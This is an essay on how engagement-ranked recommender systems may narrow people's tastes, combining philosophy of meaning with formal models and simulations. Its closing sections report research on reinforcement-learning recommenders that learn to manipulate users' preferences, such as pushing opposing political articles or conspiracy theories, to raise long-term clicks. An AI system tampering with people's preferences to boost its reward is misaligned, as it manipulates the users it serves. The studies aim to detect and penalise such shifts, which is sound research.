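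Suppose Ruth wants to learn to love Bartók's string quartets, which sound ugly to her. On three evenings she starts a recording, gives up after two minutes and watches clips instead. The log now holds three early exits and a dozen completed clips. Software that predicts what she will finish would be correct to move Bartók down the list, even though she needs to hear the quartets again to learn to love them. Brown notes that behavioural history usually counts for more in ranking than age, location or social connections, and Ruth's history reflects the taste she wants to change.

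Some standard methods assume that tastes never change. *Matrix factorisation* estimates the missing entries in a table of users' ratings, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that it treats the whole table as fixed. A common kind of *contextual bandit*, a method that tries out items and learns from the responses, likewise represents each user's tastes with an unchanging list of numbers. Platforms can retrain their models on new data, so predictions may catch up once someone has changed, but retraining helps least at the beginning, before Ruth has done anything that would show her new taste.

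A recommender could do better by learning from sequences of behaviour. It might find that other listeners who once gave up on Bartók came to him through easier pieces, and offer those to Ruth. The problem is the aim of predicting her next response. Callard makes a similar criticism of what the interview with Marshall calls the "consumer model" of education, in which students arrive with desires for the college to satisfy. She thinks students come to college to acquire desires, and that teachers should provide a supportive environment for this.

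Callard also suspects that nobody acquires values entirely passively, but told Marshall that this claim still lacked an argument. If it is right, a feed can help or hinder Ruth's efforts but cannot give her new values through exposure alone. That would rule out the crudest fear about recommenders, but not the worry that they block people's aspirations.

Trying to stop recommenders from changing anyone would be the wrong response. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to having their preferences changed, so a system should learn which changes they want. Ruth could simply tell it about Bartók. But Paul's vampire example shows that consent has limits, because people have to guess about a life they cannot yet judge, and any later approval comes from the person the change produced.

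### Contentment with a small set of options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what people can get even though they never decided to want less. Elster contrasted this unchosen change with deliberately training one's desires, as a Stoic might.

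The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, with no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently, so their earlier acceptance did not show that the water was good enough.

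Ruth's case is far less serious, and she could find the quartets with one search. She may also differ from the fox, who has seen the grapes, because she might never have heard of the things she is missing. But the point about evidence still applies. If she rates her feed nine out of ten, it may suit her well, or she may have forgotten what else she could do with an evening. Researchers could offer her a wider choice for a few months, help her get to know it, and then ask again. If she still preferred the clips, her contentment would be stronger evidence that the feed suits her.

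### The argument in full

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that combines philosophical claims with empirical ones.

1. Being content and in control of one's life does not guarantee a meaningful life, which also requires active engagement with things worth caring about. (Philosophical.)
2. People often come to care about such things by returning to what they do not yet enjoy or understand. (Empirical.)
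3. Recommenders that rank by predicted engagement show people less of this unfamiliar or difficult material than they would otherwise meet. (Empirical.)
4. Over months or years, some users therefore lose values they had or fail to develop ones they would have developed, and the rest of their lives does not make up for it. (Empirical.)
5. For some of these users, including some who are autonomous and satisfied, the missing values would have made life more meaningful. (Both: it depends on what is worth caring about and on how these people actually live.)
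6. Their contentment does not show otherwise, because it may have adapted to what the feed offered. (Philosophical, though whether it has adapted is empirical.)

Therefore, recommenders make some people's lives less meaningful, including some people who are autonomous and satisfied.

An experiment showing that the feed had narrowed what Ruth watches would support premise 3 but not premise 4, since she might never have come to value anything else even without the feed. Premise 4 is the hardest to test because it depends on what would have happened without the feed, and Ruth might have spent the same evenings watching television. The philosophical premises can also be disputed. Anyone who thinks a life is good to the extent that it feels good will reject the first.

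Value capture doesn't depend on premise 3, because a visible score could replace Ruth's reasons for playing even if her feed stayed as varied as before.

### Devotion, breadth and paternalism

One objection is that a narrow life may be a devoted one. If Ruth watched nothing but cello videos for a year and played better for it, her individual diversity would fall while her life gained meaning. Wolf's examples of meaningful lives include Cézanne's, and few people think his life would have been better with more interests. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, argues that her theory leaves out people who go deeper into something because it already interests them. A feed can serve such people very well by showing them more of it.

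The argument can allow for this, because it concerns what people come to care about rather than how many topics they watch. Devotion tends to reveal more variety within a subject. Nguyen found that a single pursuit, climbing, could offer risk, beautiful scenery, graceful movement or gruelling effort. If Ruth watched more and more cello videos but noticed less and less difference between them, "devotion" would be the wrong word. But this reply also means that researchers cannot infer a loss of meaning from a fall in diversity.

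Breadth is also of doubtful value in itself. On Wolf's account, someone who samples forty genres in a month but cares about none of them has no more meaning in their life than before. The reply is that breadth helps people find out what is worth caring about. Nguyen avoided exercise for two decades, believing it meant running on a treadmill, and came to love it only by trying many sports. Wolf likewise thinks wider experience and contact with other ways of life improve our judgements of value.

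If breadth matters mainly because it helps people find what suits them, it matters most to those who have not yet found it. Speaking to Marshall, Callard attributes to Aristotle the view that aspiration belongs to the first part of life. Callard would extend it into adulthood, in a smaller role. A narrow feed would therefore be more worrying for a fifteen-year-old than for a sixty-year-old.

There may also be a social case for breadth. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) draw on the principles of public broadcasters such as the BBC to argue that people in a diverse democracy benefit from sharing some of the same varied culture. Their commonality metric measures how far recommendations familiarise a whole population with chosen categories of work. Recommendations that score highly could benefit a society without making any particular listener's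 life more meaningful.

The third objection is that all this is paternalist, since it is unclear who has the standing to say that Ruth's clips are worth less than her cello. Some proposals are open to this objection. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009) suggested making recommenders "eudaemonic" systems that would orient people towards the best lives for them, and even considered systems that would meet needs before anyone felt them. Whoever ran such a system would have great power over other people's lives and could easily be wrong about what was good for them.

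Wolf's answer to "Who's to say?" is "no one in particular". No group has special expertise about value, so people should pool their experience and hold their judgements tentatively. Wolf admits to having no satisfactory theory of objective value. Still, one can think that Ruth is missing something without claiming a right to overrule her. On Wolf's account, overruling her would often achieve little. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone-rolling scares vultures away from a nearby community. If he doesn't care about this, it adds nothing to the meaning of his life. Similarly, filling Ruth's feed with great quartets would not make her life more meaningful if they left her cold.

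Someone who rejects objective value can still accept a version of the argument that replaces "worth caring about" with what Ruth would care about after trying more. Similarly, for readers who distrust talk of flourishing, Nguyen suggests that values adjusted in response to one's own interest and boredom are likely to give one a more engaged life. The argument then faces the difficulty Paul raised, that trying more may change Ruth, whose judgment it now relies on.

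Deferring to clicks is not neutral either. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), who want systems to use richer representations of value, point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choices reflect addiction, social pressure and passing fads as well as values. Platforms already decide how much each user response counts, and they could widen people's options without judging which ways of living are better. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) describes a proposal for recommenders that help users develop and understand their own tastes. Ferraro and colleagues would have human editors choose which categories to promote and make those editors answerable to a wider community. Someone still decides what to show people, so any platform that does this secretly or gives users no way to refuse remains open to the charge of paternalism.

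## Models and simulations of narrowing interests

The argument about meaning depends on the empirical premise that, over months or years, a feed causes some users to lose interests or keeps them from developing new ones. Nobody has followed the same people for years both with a recommender and without one. Models and simulations are a partial substitute, and much of the disagreement between them is about whether people like something more or less as they see more of it.

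### A feed with two topics

Suppose Ruth's feed covers only two topics, animals (A) and music (B). Her interest in animals, p, starts at 0.55, meaning that from an even mix she would pick animals 55 per cent of the time. After each round of viewing, her interest moves a tenth of the way towards the mix on her screen:

p′ = p + 0.1(s − p)

Here s is the share of the round's items about animals, p′ is her new interest, and 0.1 is an invented figure for how impressionable she is.

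If the feed matches her interest, so that s = p, her interest stays the same. But a system that always picks the topic with the higher predicted response will show only animals, because 0.55 is more than 0.45. Her interest then rises to 0.595 after one round and about 0.84 after ten. If the platform instead splits a fifth of the feed evenly between the two topics, regardless of predicted response, animals can fill at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of the feed, so p can never pass 0.9.

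| Round | Feed matches her interest | Only animals | A fifth of the feed split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A slight initial preference decides the outcome. If Ruth had started at 0.45, the same system would have led her to watch only music. The reserved fifth limits how far she can drift but slows the drift only a little in the early rounds.

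Matching her interest is also difficult. If each round contains a single item, which is about animals with probability p, the average interest across many such users stays at 0.55, but each user's interest fluctuates and eventually gets stuck close to 0 or 1.

This shift can be reversed. If the platform switched to an even mix after ten rounds of animals, p would fall from 0.84 to 0.62 in the next ten. The example doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which could be an evening or a year, and it doesn't establish the true value of the 0.1. It also describes only Ruth's preferences, so it doesn't show whether she still thinks music matters more.

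### Interests that strengthen themselves

In the example, Ruth's interest always moves toward the mix on her screen. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a more worrying possibility, in which interest reinforces itself. They represent a user's interest in an item, or a category of items, as a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. They call interest "degenerate" if it moves away from its starting point without limit when the system keeps showing the item.

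They distinguish weak from strong degeneracy. Under weak degeneracy, interest strays without limit from where it began but may come back. This happens if showing an item again always has some chance of raising interest that is above a certain level and of lowering interest that is below it. Interest that moved up and down purely by chance would meet this condition, so weak degeneracy is not alarming in itself. Under strong degeneracy, interest moves away and never returns. This requires two more assumptions: no single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount, and strong likes and dislikes keep growing on average by at least some minimum.

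A simple version shows when interest settles and when it keeps growing. The next value of interest is (1 + k) times the current value, plus a constant b. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. The two-topic rule has this form, with k = −0.1 and b = 0.1s, so Ruth's interest settles at s, which depends only on the feed. If k is above zero, each showing adds more to her interest the stronger it already is, so it grows exponentially. The recommender can then only slow or speed up this growth, unless it stops showing the item. The sign of k depends on how people respond to what they are shown, which Jiang and colleagues did not measure.

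They then simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and compared five recommenders. Interests changed fastest with a system that picked the items whose appeal grew most with exposure. A system with perfect information about the user's current interests came next, followed by two standard methods that mix exploration with known favourites. With all four, the feed and the user's top interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Random selection also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly. Jiang and colleagues had deliberately chosen a rule that makes interests degenerate, so the simulation can show how quickly this happens under each recommender, but not whether real interests behave this way.

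Better prediction therefore made the narrowing worse, but adding errors did not reliably reduce it. A little noise in the well-informed system sped up the narrowing, because it led the system to show items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items it had first ranked highest. Larger errors slowed it again. A growing supply of new items stopped the narrowing under random selection and, if the supply grew quickly enough, under the exploring methods, since no single item had to keep coming back. New items would offer less protection if interest attaches to categories, because Ruth's taste for dogs could keep growing even if every dog clip she saw was new.

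Because the model also treats items as independent, her interest in the cello stays the same while the clips take over, so the model describes obsession better than the loss of an interest.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, removed the independence assumption. They studied matrix factorisation, where the system describes each item by a short list of features and each user by how much they seem to value each feature. The system multiplies the two lists to get a score, which it converts into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. In this model, liking one dog clip raises the scores of similar clips.

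The crucial assumption about how users drift is that they are more likely than the system predicts to like an item with a positive score, and less likely to like one with a negative score. The gap is widest for moderate opinions and shrinks as opinions become firmer. For a user of medium sensitivity, the predicted probability of liking an item with a score of 0.7 is 67 per cent, while the true probability is 83 per cent. At a score of 2, the figures are 88.1 and 88.6 per cent.

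The gap between the system's estimate and the user's actual interest shrinks but never closes, so the system keeps raising its estimate. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary enough in their features, the process has only one fixed point, a user with no likes or dislikes. From any other start, the estimated preferences grow stronger in every round. If the features are also uncorrelated, each individual like and dislike grows stronger.

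This result follows almost directly from the model's assumption. The model defines the user's true taste as the system's estimate plus a margin, so the taste grows whenever the estimate does. If the user had a settled taste that did not depend on the estimate, the growth might stop.

Kalimeris and colleagues simulated users who liked a type of item that made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a catalogue of 100,000. Even at 0.1 per cent, the system increasingly found and recommended these items, using similar but ordinary items as a "bridge". Removing most of a harmful category may therefore do little to protect the users most drawn to it. When the system updated its estimates more slowly, its recommendations stayed more varied.

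Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a test at Facebook, which employed several of them. They chose users for whom borderline nudity, which broke no rules, made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth for three weeks, while a group of the same size saw the usual ranking. The first group saw fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

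The test is good evidence that the usual ranking showed these users more of the videos than they wanted, but it doesn't show that their taste for them had grown, which nobody measured. If seeing the videos had made people want them more, one might have expected engagement to fall when the videos became scarce.

### Drifting towards whatever is available

A system might change people's tastes without making them more extreme. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's taste and each item as arrows of the same fixed length. The closer the two arrows' directions, the more the person likes the item, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. After each recommendation, the person's arrow turns towards the item if they liked it and away if they disliked it, and it turns further the stronger their reaction.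 Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation.

If the system recommends one item repeatedly, the taste of anyone who liked it at all moves toward a perfect match with it. If c is how much the person likes the item, with 1 being a perfect match, each showing divides 1/c² − 1 by (1 + η)², where η (eta) is the person's impressionability. For example, if η is 0.1 and Ruth barely likes a clip at first (c = 0.1), c rises to 0.25 after ten showings, 0.87 after thirty, and above 0.99 after fifty.

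A system that aims only to please Ruth can therefore do so easily, by repeatedly showing her any item she already mildly likes, and it does not need to find the one she would love most. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total enjoyment she misses, compared with perfect recommendations throughout, stays below a fixed limit however long this continues. By the model's measure she ends up fully satisfied, but critics of adapted preferences distrust this kind of contentment.

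The model predicts that tastes will become less varied across users, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". If each person keeps getting the available item nearest to their taste, the tastes of everyone near the same item converge on it. A thousand listeners who liked string quartets in slightly different ways would come to like them in the same way. Other groups can gather around other items, so the population need not split into hostile camps.

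A system can avoid changing people's tastes by showing them a random mix of items. Showing only the closest match still pulls them towards that match. If Ruth's taste lies midway between baroque and folk music, showing her only one of them will move her towards it, but choosing between them by coin toss each time can keep her near the middle. When tastes are represented as arrows, this mix is the equivalent of the matched feed in the two-topic example.

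The proof assumes that suitable items lie on different sides of the person's starting taste, that the system knows that taste or can infer it from reactions, and that the person becomes less impressionable over time. If impressionability stays constant, the taste never settles. Holding tastes still would also poorly serve people who want to change theirs, such as a listener trying to learn to love Bartók.

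### Growing tired of a favourite

In all these models except the simplest, liking something leads to liking it more. But people can also tire of a favourite song when they hear it too often. Knight, a marketing researcher at the University of Toronto, published a model of this effect in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026 and summarises it in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. In the model, enjoyment follows an inverted U, rising as a style becomes familiar and falling once the listener has had too much of it.

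Suppose Ruth's enjoyment of a Bartók quartet is 2 out of 10 at first, 8 by the tenth hearing and 3 by the hundredth. Engagement is hard to interpret in such cases because a low score may mean that the music is bad, that she hasn't heard it enough or that she has heard it too often.

Knight describes two ways for a platform to go wrong. It may understand the curve but plan too few steps ahead. Platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, but tastes can take years to form, so a platform that stops testing at Ruth's third hearing will reject the quartet. Alternatively, a platform may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and overlook the effect of its own past recommendations. Its predictions can then become extremely accurate while it serves listeners badly. If it predicts that Ruth won't enjoy Bartók, it never plays her enough of his music for that to change, so the prediction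 stays correct.

In *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, a news report on the article, Dolan (2026) adds that a system that misreads engagement eventually stops exploring. It can also fall into "straddling", alternating between a good item it has overplayed and a mediocre one without learning that a rest would restore the good one's appeal. Knight checked the mathematics with a thousand simulated runs and used no human participants.

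In this model, moderate prediction errors make listeners better off in the long run, because they give listeners a break from their favourites and a chance to hear unfamiliar styles. Too many errors hurt, since the recommendations then stop reflecting listeners' known tastes. Jiang and colleagues found that small errors could make matters worse. The two results are compatible because in their model an error may uncover an item with an even stronger pull, while in Knight's every pull eventually weakens. Whether exploration helps therefore depends on how people respond to repetition. Exploration also has to be persistent, because Ruth would never reach a tenth hearing if a quartet came up only once among thousands of other random items.

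Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the best-selling genre in America. Knight imagines an algorithm testing it on disco and funk fans in 1978, recording low engagement and dropping it. But hip-hop grew through parties and records even though radio stations were also reluctant to play it for years. The model applies most strongly where a platform controls nearly all discovery, because a listener whose friends play music for her can hear something a tenth time without the platform.

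The inverted U also changes how narrowing feels to the user. A user with a narrow feed is delighted with it in Dean and Morgenstern's model but bored with it in Knight's. Researchers could test which model fits better by asking people to rate the same style repeatedly as they hear more of it.

### Users who notice and pull back

Most of these models assume that people absorb whatever they are shown. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead lets users resist recommendations by not clicking on them. It represents a person's opinion, such as a political view or a taste in films, as a number between −1 and 1. When the person clicks on a recommendation, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of people around them and the recommendation. When they don't click, the average leaves out the recommendation.

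The effect can be seen in a simpler case, where Ruth's own current opinion replaces other people's opinions. She starts at 0, and the feed always recommends 1. Her original and current opinions each have a weight of 0.4, and the recommendation has a weight of 0.2. If she always clicks, her opinion rises to one third and stays there. If she then stops clicking, it moves halfway back to 0 in each round.

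Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare a user who clicks with a fixed probability with a "reactive" one, who lowers that probability whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it started. The reactive user's opinion drifts less. If the recommendations and friends' views are far enough from the user's own, the probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run. Clicking less means missing content the user would have enjoyed, so the strategy is worthwhile only for someone who cares enough about keeping their opinion. The platform earns from clicks, so it prefers users who don't react. The feed can still influence a reactive user through friends who keep clicking.

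This is encouraging, but two of the model's assumptions exclude much of the original worry. One is that users remember their starting opinion and notice how far they have moved from it, whereas critics fear change that people don't notice. The other is that the starting opinion never changes and always pulls people back, which rules out permanent change. The reactive user's probability of clicking also never rises again after a cut, so in practice the advice is to use the feed less and less, and eventually to give it up.

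### The diversity paradox

The models described so far track one person's tastes. Other simulations track what many people consume, and some produce the *diversity paradox*, in which individual diversity rises while collective diversity falls.

A recommender can broaden what individuals consume while making them more alike. Suppose Ruth plays ten cello pieces a week, a neighbour plays ten jazz tracks and a third person plays ten folk songs. If a recommender leads Ruth and the folk fan to spend half their listening on jazz, both listen more widely than before, and the neighbour's listening is unchanged. But jazz has gone from a third of all listening to two thirds, and the three people's listening has become more similar.

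*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, 2019) models users who are unsure what they will enjoy. In the model, users who dislike risk stay close to what they know. Recommendations give them information about unfamiliar items, which makes each user more willing to explore but also steers users towards the same choices.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, reach a more pessimistic result. Their simulated users also don't know exactly what they will enjoy, and they pay more attention to items placed higher in the list. The feedback loop makes users' choices more alike than they would be if everyone received recommendations that fitted their tastes, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users can end up consuming the same things even though their tastes still differ.

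Recommendation can also make demand less concentrated. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations moved viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones.

### Two simulated years of shopping and music

The most detailed recent simulation is in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). It starts from two sets of real records. The first, after filtering, covers Amazon purchases of 1,448 items by 1,021 American customers who volunteered their data for research. (Examples such as "coffee" suggest that the items are kinds of product, not individual products.) The second covers 366 users of the music service Last.fm and 9,254 artists.

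Barlacchi and colleagues used six months of real data to train and test eight recommenders, ranging from a simple method that suggests items similar to past choices to several neural networks. They then simulated the next 24 months. Each day, every simulated person chose as many items as the real person had. At the end of each month, the recommender was retrained on the new choices.

The main setting is the adoption rate, the probability that a person takes an item from the recommender's list of twenty instead of choosing alone. Barlacchi and colleagues tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A person choosing alone picks from a set made up of 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent items they have often chosen before and 20 per cent items new to them. The researchers ran every combination of dataset, recommender and adoption rate five times to reduce the effect of chance.

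They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all items have equal shares and approaches 1 when one item has nearly the whole total. If Ruth has played four artists ten times each, her Gini coefficient is 0. If she has played one of them 37 times and the others once each, it is about 0.68. A higher individual Gini coefficient therefore means lower individual diversity. The collective version applies the same formula to everyone's combined choices.

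At the end of the two years, individual diversity was often higher when users relied more on recommendations. On Last.fm, this was true of all eight recommenders, and the difference was large. On Amazon, the difference was small, and for some recommenders diversity fell at moderate adoption rates and rose again at higher ones.

Collective diversity on Amazon generally fell as adoption rose. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. With SpectralCF and two other recommenders, the average overlap between people's purchases more than doubled. The Amazon results therefore showed a version of the diversity paradox, though a weak one on the individual side. On Last.fm, individual diversity mostly rose, while collective diversity changed only mildly and irregularly.

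On Last.fm, the SpectralCF recommender brought artists almost no new listeners. People spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, so the diversity of each person's listening rose while their horizons probably stayed about the same.

Barlacchi and colleagues also tracked individual diversity from month to month and found that it fell throughout the two years at every fixed adoption rate, on both Amazon and Last.fm. At higher rates, diversity started higher but followed the same downward trend. They conclude that the gains in individual diversity are "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

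But diversity also fell in the runs with an adoption rate of zero, where nobody ever took a recommendation. Recommendation therefore cannot be the only cause of the decline, and because the trends were similar at all five rates, it is unclear whether recommendation contributes at all.

Habit is one alternative explanation for the narrowing. When people in this simulation choose without a recommender, four in ten of their options are things they have often chosen before. Choosing an item makes it more likely to be an option again, which also creates a feedback loop.

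The way of counting may be another. The formula uses the number of times a person has ever consumed each item, so the counts build up over the two years. Suppose that every month Ruth plays Bach ten times and two artists who are new to her once each. Her Gini coefficient keeps rising even though her habits never change.

| Time | Total plays of Bach | Other artists, one play each | Gini, latest month only | Gini, whole history |
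|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 months | 20 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 24 months | 240 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

By this measure, Ruth's diversity has fallen sharply, even though she has discovered 48 artists. The formula counts only artists she has played, so each new artist enters with a single play and makes the distribution look more unequal. It is unclear whether this explains much of the decline that Barlacchi and colleagues report, but measured inequality is likely to rise somewhat whenever people have lasting favourites and keep trying new things.

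The comparison between adoption rates is less affected by the problem, because all the simulated histories are the same length at any given moment. It is also the better measure of recommendation's effect. If diversity falls for everyone but stays higher among people who follow recommendations, recommendation has made what they consume more varied than it would otherwise have been. On Last.fm, that gain seems real within the simulation.

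However, the size of the gain depends on what the recommender is compared with. Barlacchi and colleagues compare it with people who choose mostly from hits and old favourites. The same recommender might seem to narrow interests if it were compared with more adventurous people, who ask friends or browse record shops.

The simulation also cannot show changes in people's tastes, only in what they consume. When people choose alone, the formula that scores their options depends on an item's popularity, how evenly the person has consumed in the past, and chance. It includes no lasting liking for the cello, which stays among Ruth's options only because she has played it before.

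Barlacchi and colleagues have published their code, so others could calculate the Gini coefficient separately for each month. If monthly diversity held steady at an adoption rate of zero, the decline found at that rate would be a result of the counting method. If monthly diversity fell at zero but fell faster at higher rates, that would be evidence that recommendation speeds up a narrowing already under way through habit.

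## Models of systems that change or freeze what users want

In most of the models described so far, tastes drift as a side effect of showing people what they like now. A recommender that plans ahead may also change tastes because doing so can raise the score it is optimizing.

Such recommenders usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. Its planning length is the number of future steps it takes into account. Suppose Ruth clicks on half the cello videos she sees and 40 per cent of the animal clips. Cello videos don't change her tastes, but each animal clip raises her chance of clicking on the next one by two percentage points. A system that considers only the next recommendation will pick a cello video. Over twenty recommendations, though, cello videos would bring 10 clicks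 on average and animal clips 11.8. With a planning length of 12 or more, the system gets more clicks by showing her only animal clips.

A recommender system can change users' tastes without anyone intending it. When engineers choose clicks as the reward, training favours any sequence of recommendations that brings in more clicks, even if the software has no concept of taste. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because there may be more content for them or the people who hold them may click more reliably. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable.

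However, a rise in later clicks doesn't prove that preferences have changed. If the system introduces Ruth to a cello channel she had never heard of, she will click more because she knows of more things that suit her existing tastes.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for changing people's opinions or preferences to raise long-term engagement. They call tampering "learnable" if a system can affect users' preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. They say a system "exploits" tampering only if its recommendations differ from those it would have learnt to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

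They trained a recommender on five simulated users, each of whom saw thirty political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. After seeing an article from the opposing side, a user became more likely to click on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the recommender first tested their reactions, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and finally showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It tampered with every user except the centrist.

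Ordinary training can therefore find such a strategy if one exists. Whether one exists for real readers depends on how they respond to opposing views, and the simulation based those responses on a much simplified version of findings about social media users.

### Forecasting a shift before it happens

A platform that wanted to avoid such effects would need to predict them before releasing a new recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, or preference vector, which can change over time. As in matrix factorisation, they multiply this vector by an item's list of numbers to get the item's value to the user. If Ruth's preferences are 0.3 for animals and 0.9 for music, a dog clip has a value of 0.3 to her and a cello lesson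 0.9.

Platforms record what users saw and chose, but not these numbers, so the method must infer them using an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. In the simulations, the probability of choosing an item is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the item's value to the person and β (beta) measures how consistently the person picks what they value most. If Ruth is offered the lesson and the dog clip, she picks the lesson 65 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 92 per cent of the time when β is 4.

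The researchers then trained a neural network on records of past lists and choices. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and training adjusts these estimates until they predict the choices people actually made. To forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet, the researchers had it produce a list, simulated the user's choice, added both to the history and repeated the process.

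They tested this on simulated users because they could compare the estimates with the true preferences only in simulation. These users followed a rule adapted from economics and moved towards preferences they expected to be easy to satisfy, rather like Elster's fox. The researchers also made β depend on taste, so that users with certain preferences chose more consistently and brought in more engagement. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving users towards those preferences. In these simulations, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rule.

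### Safe shifts and their price

A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, which lets them avoid defining bad changes. Any recommender whose effects differ greatly from these shifts deserves a closer look.

One candidate baseline is no change at all, which they consider crude because people change anyway. The other is how preferences would develop if the user saw randomly chosen items. A random feed removes the recommender's power to select, but it is a substitute for the ideal comparison, which would be with someone who could survey all the available content and decide freely what to make of it. No such person exists.

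The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[x·u − x·u_safe]

Here x is the item the user chooses at each step, u is their preferences under the recommender, and u_safe is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the steps. Suppose the feed has moved Ruth to 0.9 for animals and 0.2 for music, and she picks the dog clip. It is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.3 to her former self, so this choice adds 0.6 to the total. Choosing a cello lesson would subtract 0.7. The formula therefore measures how much less her choices would have been worth to her under the safe shift, not how much she has changed.

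Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders that planned only one step ahead with ones that planned further. They also trained a "penalised" version of each, whose reward gave equal weight to the user's current preferences, their initial ones and those they would have had with a random feed. The table shows the average value of a user's choices, added up over time, judged by each of these three sets of preferences. Totals may differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

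| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short planning | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short planning, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, longer planning raised engagement by nearly a third, but users ended up choosing things that would have had slightly negative value to them at the start. Short planning moved preferences in the same direction, but less far.

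The penalised systems have the highest totals partly because the researchers trained them to maximise that total. The penalty's effect on engagement is more informative. Among the long-planning systems, it cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by 30 per cent. Few platforms would agree with the paper that this loss is slight.

These figures come from systems with perfect access to the simulated users. Among long-planning systems trained on the neural network's forecasts instead, the penalised one still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36. But the network estimated the worse system's total at 7.17, more than twice its real value. It ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated how harmful the worse one was by this standard.

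The random feed is also a questionable baseline. It moved the simulated users' preferences too, in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders. On a real platform, its influence would depend on what people happen to upload. A system that helped Ruth to love Bartók would be penalised if a random feed would never have done the same.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a system that plans far ahead would act on its incentive, and that their "preferences" describe behaviour at one moment. The method therefore cannot detect a change in values. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They want designers to regulate how a system influences the development of all four. A single list of numbers inferred from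 clicks would mix the layers, so a limit on changes to it might restrict a passing craze for dog clips but miss Ruth's gradual loss of interest in the orchestra.

### When the person doing the judging changes

If a system changes what someone wants, it is unclear whether to judge the result by their old preferences or their new ones, and better forecasts would not solve this problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the problem using reward functions, which are rules that give each outcome a score. Most methods assume that a person has one such function. In the paper's framework, the function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the system's actions can change that state.

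In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't believe in conspiracies at first and rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates each showing at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals are as follows.

| Planning length | Show conspiracies at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
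| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
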